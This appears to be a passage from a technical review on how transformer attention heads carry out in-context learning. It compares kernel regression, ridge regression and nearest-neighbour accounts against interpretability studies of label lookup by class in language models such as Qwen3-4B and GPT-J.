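Kernel ridge regression is a third way to use a kernel. It fits a function to all the labels at once, with a penalty λ that keeps the function small. *Cubit* gives its prediction as

ŷ = k(q)ᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹y,

where k(q) lists the kernel values between the query and the examples, and K those between every pair of examples. The inverse matrix takes account of overlap, so that two similar examples do not count as two independent pieces of evidence. When λ is very large, the inverse is close to 1/λ times the identity, and the prediction becomes a one-step kernel update with a small learning rate. *Cubit* identifies the product k(q)ᵀy with Nadaraya–Watson regression, but without division by the kernel sum it is the one-step update.

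The table compares these rules on the four examples at 10°, 30°, 60° and 120°, with labels +1, −1, −1 and +1. It uses a Gaussian kernel with β = 5 and a penalty λ = 0.1. In both gradient rules, each example adds its label times its similarity to the query.

| Rule | Query at 0° | Same query, 30° example repeated | Change at 0° if every label rises by 10 | Query at 240° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 1 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
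| Kernel regression (softmax attention) | 0.22 | −0.09 | 10 | 0.72 |
| One-step kernel update | 0.33 | −0.18 | 15.2 | 0.001 |
| Kernel ridge regression | 1.15 | 1.18 | 7.9 | 0.001 |
| One-step linear update | −0.88 | −1.75 | 18.5 | 0.72 |

Kernel ridge regression predicts more than 1 at 0° because its fitted function rises from the negative example at 30° to the positive one at 10° and keeps rising. Repeating the 30° example changes the sign of the predictions from kernel regression and the one-step kernel update, but hardly affects kernel ridge regression, which already fits that label well.

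Two tests distinguish kernel regression from both kernel alternatives. Raising all the labels by the same amount raises the kernel regression prediction by that amount, because its weights sum to one. For the query at 240°, which is far from every example, only the two alternatives return almost zero.

A single softmax head that averages labels must behave as the kernel regression row describes. The tests are more informative for models with several heads or layers, which can combine averages into other rules. For example, adding a constant to every label would not change the prediction of He and colleagues' two-head model, because its output multipliers cancel.

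Language-modelling experiments suggest that the inverse matrix improves on ordinary attention. With 125 million parameters and training sequences of 512 tokens, *Cubit* reached a loss of 3.417 on a collection of books, compared with 3.451 for a standard transformer. *Cubit* also rescales the values, so the inverse may not account for the whole gain.

Deeper transformers can approach such a fit by repeated gradient steps, without computing an inverse. In *Efficient and Minimax Optimal In-context Nonparametric Regression with Transformers*, the transformer gives more weight to examples nearer the query, then fits a polynomial to the weighted examples using a number of gradient steps proportional to log n.

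### Where each description fits

For a single softmax head, the best description depends on β, the number of examples and the distribution of their inputs:

| Conditions | Best description |
|---|---|
| β times the spread of scores is well below 1 | Average label plus a linear gradient step |
| Gaussian inputs, linear labels, and ln n well above β² qᵀΣq | Linear function of the query |
| Gaussian inputs and β² qᵀΣq well above ln n | Label of the example farthest out in the query's direction |
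| Inputs of equal length and moderate β | Kernel regression over a neighbourhood |
| Inputs of equal length and β well above the critical scale | Nearest-neighbour rule |

These conditions can overlap. On a linear task with inputs of equal length, a long prompt and a moderate β, the output is both a kernel average and a linear function of the query.

Bohbot and colleagues fine-tuned BigBird, a transformer for long texts, to sort scientific papers into 11 categories with 86.4% accuracy. Accuracy was still 84.5% when each query could attend to only 1,101 randomly sampled tokens, about a quarter of the maximum. Sampling would usually remove a query's best match, so the classification cannot depend heavily on finding that exact token. However, long documents repeat themselves, so a similar token may often have remained. Recovery was slower for documents with sharper attention, as the theory predicts.

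## Do trained language models copy the label of the nearest example?

Trained language models copy labels from examples that resemble the query. But in the most detailed study so far, an example counts as similar when it belongs to the query's class, and the model uses all the examples of that class together to answer. Models also depart from the nearest example's label when they have already learned the task or when the prompt states a rule.

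### Nearest-neighbour heads

*Understanding In-Context Learning in Transformers and LLMs* (Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues, 2023) introduces a task in which the nearest-neighbour rule gives the right answer. Each prompt contains 100 inputs of ten bits. The first 20 have random labels of 0 or 1, and each of the other 80 has the label of its nearest neighbour among the earlier inputs. Transformers trained from scratch on this task predicted the last label correctly in 100% of prompts. Three architectures without softmax attention did worse, with RetNet at 90.6%, Hyena at 85.5% and an LSTM at 79.1%.

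Transformers don't use the nearest-neighbour rule when they are trained on a task that a different rule solves better. In one such task, the label is the logical AND of some of 28 bits, any of which may be negated. The nearest-neighbour rule is right 81.3% of the time on this task, while transformers trained on the task reached 100%.

Bhattamishra and colleagues froze the pretrained weights of GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, and trained only new input and output layers. The model reached close to 100% accuracy on the 80 labels that follow the nearest-neighbour rule. A frozen transformer of the same size with random weights did little better than chance, so pretraining on text must have produced something that can carry out the rule.

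To find the attention heads involved, they measured how much attention weight each head placed on the label of the earlier input most similar, by cosine, to the current one. A head's score was the average of this weight over the last 40 inputs in each of 100 prompts of 80 inputs. In each run, 8 to 10 of the model's 1,200 heads scored above 0.5.

A head can score above 0.5 without always attending to the nearest neighbour. It scores 0.6 if it puts all its weight there for 60% of inputs and none for the rest, or if it puts 60% of its weight there for every input. The score also measures only where a head attends, not whether that affects the prediction. Training fitted the input layer to this task, so that layer could arrange the inputs to suit the frozen heads. The experiment therefore shows that pretrained heads can follow the nearest-neighbour rule, but not whether they do so on ordinary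 text.

### Similarity as the model measures it

In *Explaining Emergent In-Context Learning as Kernel Regression*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, prompts of labelled film reviews. For each of the model's 448 attention heads, they averaged the labels, weighted by the head's attention, and compared the result with the model's answer. The best head's average matched the answer 89.2% of the time.

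Some of this agreement is inevitable, because the model and the head's average are both usually right. Their accuracies were 89.6% and 86.4%, so they would agree about 79% of the time even if their errors were independent. Choosing the best of 448 heads also raises the measured agreement somewhat. On five other tasks, the best head for each task matched 63% to 84% of answers.

Kernel regression worked best when it measured similarity with the model's own features. Han and colleagues tested it on the film reviews, and it was right 78.9% of the time with features from GPT-J's best head, but only 50.3% and 52.3% of the time, close to chance, with vectors from two standard sentence encoders. The heads that best matched GPT-J's answers also tended to attend to reviews that GPT-J would continue in a similar way to the query, although the correlation was not high.

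*How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?* (Yu and Ananiadou, 2024) describes the query and key matrices of such heads as two halves of a learned metric. The paper studies GPT-J and Llama-7B on five sentence-classification datasets, with the meaningless labels "foo" and "bar". In this account, early layers collect each example's features at its label. In a few later heads, W_Q and W_K compare these features with those at the end of the prompt, and the value matrix passes on the label. This comparison is the learned similarity qᵀMx_i from the earlier analysis, applied to features the model has already processed.

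They identified 12 important heads in each model, six for each label. Setting the six heads for the correct label to zero cut average accuracy from 87.6% to 24.4%. Guessing would give 50%, so the models were now mostly giving the other label. On prompts where the other label was correct, removing the same heads raised accuracy to about 99%. Removing one label's heads therefore shifts predictions toward the other label, and the drop to 24.4% overstates how much of the models' ability depends on the removed heads.

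Position also affects these results. In the main prompts, the two examples with the correct label always come last, so a head could favour them because they are recent. Those examples received less attention when Yu and Ananiadou moved them to the front. Removing the positional signal from the 12 heads reduced the variation in accuracy between orderings by 23% in Llama-7B and 11% in GPT-J.

The same account explains why models favour the more common label in a prompt, because a label with more examples receives more total weight. Kernel regression also has this bias, but the nearest-neighbour rule does not.

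*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains in general terms that the measure of similarity can change from layer to layer because attention compares hidden states that already mix information from the whole preceding text. A head in one layer can therefore act like nearest-neighbour retrieval, while a head in a later layer matches more abstract features.

### A lookup by class

*Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* (2024) outlined a process that ends with the model finding examples close to the query in a subspace relevant to the task, then copying their label representations to the query. Disabling steps of this process seriously harmed performance, though the paper also found other mechanisms working in parallel.

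Gao and Gao (2026) traced such a process in much more detail in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*. They studied three base models, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on prompts of up to 12 short labelled sentences. Most prompts had two classes, such as sentences about animals and about food, with arbitrary labels like "foo" and "bar". Their main measure is the margin, the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one, in nats. Each additional nat multiplies the odds of the right label by about 2.7.

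The process has three main steps:

1. **Storing the class.** About twenty writer heads in the middle layers attend from each label back to the sentence before it. They add the sentence's class to the vector at the label, which then holds both the class and the label's identity.
2. **Reading the query.** Other heads compute the class of the query at the end of the prompt. In Qwen3-4B, just two heads supply about 40% of this signal.
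3. **Matching and copying.** About ninety reader heads in the upper layers compare the query's class with the stored classes and copy the labels of the examples that match.

The theory assumes the first step, in which information about an input reaches its label, by packing both into a single token. In these models, however, the label receives mainly the sentence's class, so the attention heads that read from the label have little information about which particular sentence is nearest.

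To test the account, Gao and Gao ran a model on pairs of prompts that differed in one respect and copied internal vectors from one run to the other. When the prompts differed only in having "foo" and "bar" swapped, copying the values of eight sharp readers in Qwen3-4B changed the margin by −2.16 nats, while copying their keys changed it by +0.56 nats. When the prompts differed in the class of one sentence, the keys had the larger effect (−0.55 nats, against +0.10 for the values). This matches the roles of keys and values in the theory.

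No single reader head is essential. Removing twenty of them lowered the margin by 0.74 nats, while removing twenty random heads from the same layers had almost no effect. No head directly adds more than 0.2 nats, so at least seven heads must contribute to produce a margin of 1.3 nats. A trained model has no single β for this task because its answer combines many heads of different sharpness.

Earlier layers limit which classes the lookup can use. The models never learned to classify words by their third letter or by whether their length was odd or even, however many examples the prompt contained. Their vectors did not represent these properties in a linearly readable form. When Gao and Gao added the missing class signal by hand, accuracy on such prompts rose from 50% to 71%.

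The experiments showed no step that resembles a gradient update. However, one step of gradient descent with a kernel can produce the same weighted average, so these results do not distinguish gradient descent from a lookup.

### How readers divide their attention

These reader heads put any attention not used on the examples on the first position of the prompt, known as an attention sink. Weight on the sink shrinks the prediction much as weight on the query's own token did in the earlier analysis, although the sink's contents also affect the answer somewhat.

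Because the readers use an ordinary softmax, Gao and Gao could predict the total weight W that a head gives to the matching examples. If k of the n examples match the query's class,

W = k·e^L / (k·e^L + (n − k) + C).

Here L is the scaled score gap between a matching example and a non-matching one, or βγ in the earlier notation. C is the total weight on the sink and all the other tokens, as a multiple of the weight on one non-matching example. If e^L is 4 and C is 10, six matching examples out of twelve get 24/40 of the weight, or 0.60, and two out of twelve get 8/28, or 0.29.

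They fitted these constants for each head on prompts of 12 examples with two to six classes. The formula came within 0.1 of the measured weight for 127 of 140 heads in Qwen3-4B and 124 of 125 in Llama-3.2-3B. With the same constants, it predicted the weights in prompts with one example per class with median errors of 0.07 and 0.04.

The formula failed on longer prompts. With 18 examples, the median errors rose to 0.15 and 0.13, roughly twice the limit of 0.07 that Gao and Gao had set in advance. For more than 90% of heads, it predicted too much weight on the matching examples.

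This is because each head divides a nearly fixed total weight among the matching examples, so the average weight per example falls as more are added. One reader head in Qwen3-4B gave them 18% of its weight in total when there were six and 19% when there were nine, so the average fell from 3.0% to 2.1%. Under the formula, the total could have risen to as much as 25%.

Attention to the sink also stayed almost constant. With fixed scores, adding examples would draw weight away from the sink, so the scores must change as the prompt grows. Gao and Gao have no explanation for this. Attention disperses over the individual examples of a class, but the total weight on the class does not shrink.

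### Blending within a class

If the model copied the label of the nearest sentence, the individual sentences should matter. Gao and Gao tested this in Qwen3-4B by replacing one sentence in prompts of six examples while keeping its label. A sentence of the other class changed the margin by −2.87 nats, which cuts the odds of the right label by a factor of about 18. A different sentence of the same class and length changed it by only +0.08, an effect too small to distinguish from zero. (The effect of changing the class depends heavily on the prompts. In the other two models, it ranged from −0.23 to −2.05 nats.)

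This comparison alone does not rule out copying from the nearest sentence. If that sentence is removed, the next nearest will usually have the same label, so a model that copies would still give the same answer.

The attention weights are stronger evidence. The sharpest readers in Qwen3-4B put 60% to 80% of their weight on six matching examples, an average of 10% to 13% each. A single reader's scores vary by about 0.5 nats between examples, so its weights vary by a factor of only about 1.6. No single example can dominate when the weights are this even and their total is nearly fixed.

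The models therefore look up labels by similarity, but they blend the examples of a class instead of copying from the single nearest sentence. This is the cluster case from the earlier analysis, with each class as a cluster. The task encourages blending because the label depends only on the class, so distinguishing between examples of the same class doesn't improve the prediction. Attention might be sharper if labels varied within a class.

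Trained language models depart more clearly from the nearest-neighbour rule when prompts contain only one example per class. One example per class is enough for the rule, but accuracy was about 20%. It rose to 60–80% with two examples per class and 96% with six.

Gao and Gao traced this to a signal that indicates whether any label in the prompt repeats. Without a repeat, the readers attend mostly to the sink, and one put 0.91 of its weight there. In three readers, artificially adding the signal lowered the sink's scaled score by 1.75 to 3.65 nats relative to the matching examples. The effect differs between models, with Qwen3-4B giving a label on 10% of prompts without a repeat and Llama-3.2-3B on 67%.

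A small transformer trained from scratch, with four layers and 3.4 million parameters, suggests why the repeat signal exists. The model learned to store and look up classes, but it developed the signal only when the training data made retrieval unreliable for labels that never repeated. In ordinary text, most words that follow an arrow or a colon are not labels to copy, so pretraining may produce the signal for a similar reason.

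The reader heads also give more weight to recent examples. The difference between the first and last examples is 0.5 to 0.85 nats, so the last gets up to 2.3 times the weight of the first. About two dozen other heads counteract this by lowering the probability of the most recent label. Removing those heads raised the margin by 1.39 nats but left the model biased towards whichever label came last.

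Labels that carry meaning weaken the lookup further. When the labels were words such as "animal" and "food", the margin in Qwen3-4B was 5.40 nats. After Gao and Gao swapped the two words throughout the examples, the margin for the label that the examples now supported was only 0.35 nats. The nearest-neighbour rule would have followed the swap completely. About half of the original margin therefore came from the examples and half from the meaning of the words. Larger models in the Qwen3 family followed the examples more closely, with the margin after the swap rising from −0.03 nats at 0.6 billion parameters to 1.05 at 8 billion.

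### Agreement with a nearest-neighbour classifier

Narnoli and Surdeanu (2026), in *The Alchemy of Thought*, compared language models' answers with those of nearest-neighbour classifiers. For each test item, they used a sentence encoder to select the most similar training examples and gave them to both. With one example in the prompt, the classifier is the 1-NN rule, so a model that copied the example's label would always agree with the classifier.

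The table shows their results for GPT-4o-mini. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, from 0 for none to 1 for identical answers.

| Dataset | Accuracy of 1-NN | Accuracy of GPT-4o-mini, one example | Kappa, one example | Kappa, ten examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| News Category | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| SST-2 | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Implicit Prompts | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
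| SemEval-2019 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| AuTexTification | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.16 | 0.09 |

(With ten examples, the comparison is with a majority vote.)

On SST-2, a set of film reviews, the model did not copy the nearest example's label. The model was right 92% of the time, while that label was right only 68% of the time. If their errors were independent, these accuracies would give a kappa of about 0.30, so the measured 0.37 suggests the example had little influence. On AG News, independent errors would give a kappa of about 0.62, assuming four equally common classes. The measured 0.82 is well above that, so the model and the nearest-neighbour classifier tend to make the same mistakes there.

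Agreement was higher on datasets with more relevant examples, with a correlation of about 0.68 across the six datasets. Narnoli and Surdeanu conclude that models behave like a nearest-neighbour classifier when the examples are relevant and otherwise rely on what they learned in training. However, six datasets is a small sample, and relevance may not be the cause of the higher agreement, because both methods were also accurate on the two datasets where they agreed most, and that alone raises kappa.

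The models' predictions agreed slightly more with those of nearest neighbours than with those of logistic regression. This is weak evidence against gradient-based accounts, because logistic regression is only a simple linear classifier.

### Copying against a rule

In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) built prompts in which copying from a similar example gives the wrong answer. Each prompt defines word endings for four attribute values, such as "-or" for big, "-um" for one and "-nak" for many. It then shows three of the four combinations on invented words and asks for the fourth. The correct form for "big many wug" is "wug-or-nak". The example "big one zud" has the form "zud-or-um", so a model that copies its endings produces "wug-or-um".

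Of the 17 models tested, six gave the copied form at least 70% of the two answers' combined probability, eight gave it at most 30%, and three fell in between. Size does not explain the difference, since Pythia-12B mostly copied while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B mostly followed the definitions.

In the Pythia models that favoured copying, blocking attention to the example's conflicting ending changed the balance about twice as much as blocking attention to the requested value ("many"). In the models that favoured the definitions, blocking attention to the requested value had several times the effect of blocking attention to the ending.

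In OLMo-2-7B, copying from the similar example dominated only early in pretraining. The requested value became more influential than the example's ending between 336 billion and 630 billion training tokens. Accuracy on the task didn't rise above chance until about 1.5 trillion tokens, so reducing copying was not enough to produce the right answer. Similarly, when Yang and colleagues penalised attention to the copied ending in a small model, the model still could not construct the missing form.

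This is a harder test than ordinary classification, where a similar example usually has the right label. Which example is nearest also depends partly on how distance is defined, because another example in the prompt shares the word "many" with the query.

### What fine-tuning rewards

In the single-layer theory, the nearest example has the right label in every training prompt. In *Contrast Matters*, Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026) show how language models behave when the usefulness of similar examples varies. They fine-tuned four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on translation and other tasks, with labelled examples in the prompt, and varied how they selected those examples.

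Models fine-tuned with randomly chosen examples gradually lost the ability to use a similar one. Their accuracy barely changed as the examples became more similar to the query, and with very similar examples it fell below that of models fine-tuned with no examples. Models fine-tuned with only similar examples used close matches well but did worse when none was available, and they became somewhat more likely to copy a label regardless of its input.

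To distinguish copying by similarity from indiscriminate copying, Malu and colleagues put a paraphrase of the query in the prompt and shuffled the labels. A model that copies by similarity should return the label paired with the paraphrase, even though it is wrong. Their copy score measures how closely the output resembles one of the other labels.

One of those other labels is the correct answer to the query, so a model that ignores the examples and translates well can also get a high copy score. This probably doesn't explain the result, because the models trained on random examples relied most on their own knowledge but had lower copy scores.

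Training worked best with a mixture of prompts. Some had only random examples, some had only similar ones, and some had one similar example among random ones. The resulting models could still use a close match, but had lower copy scores than models trained on similar examples alone.
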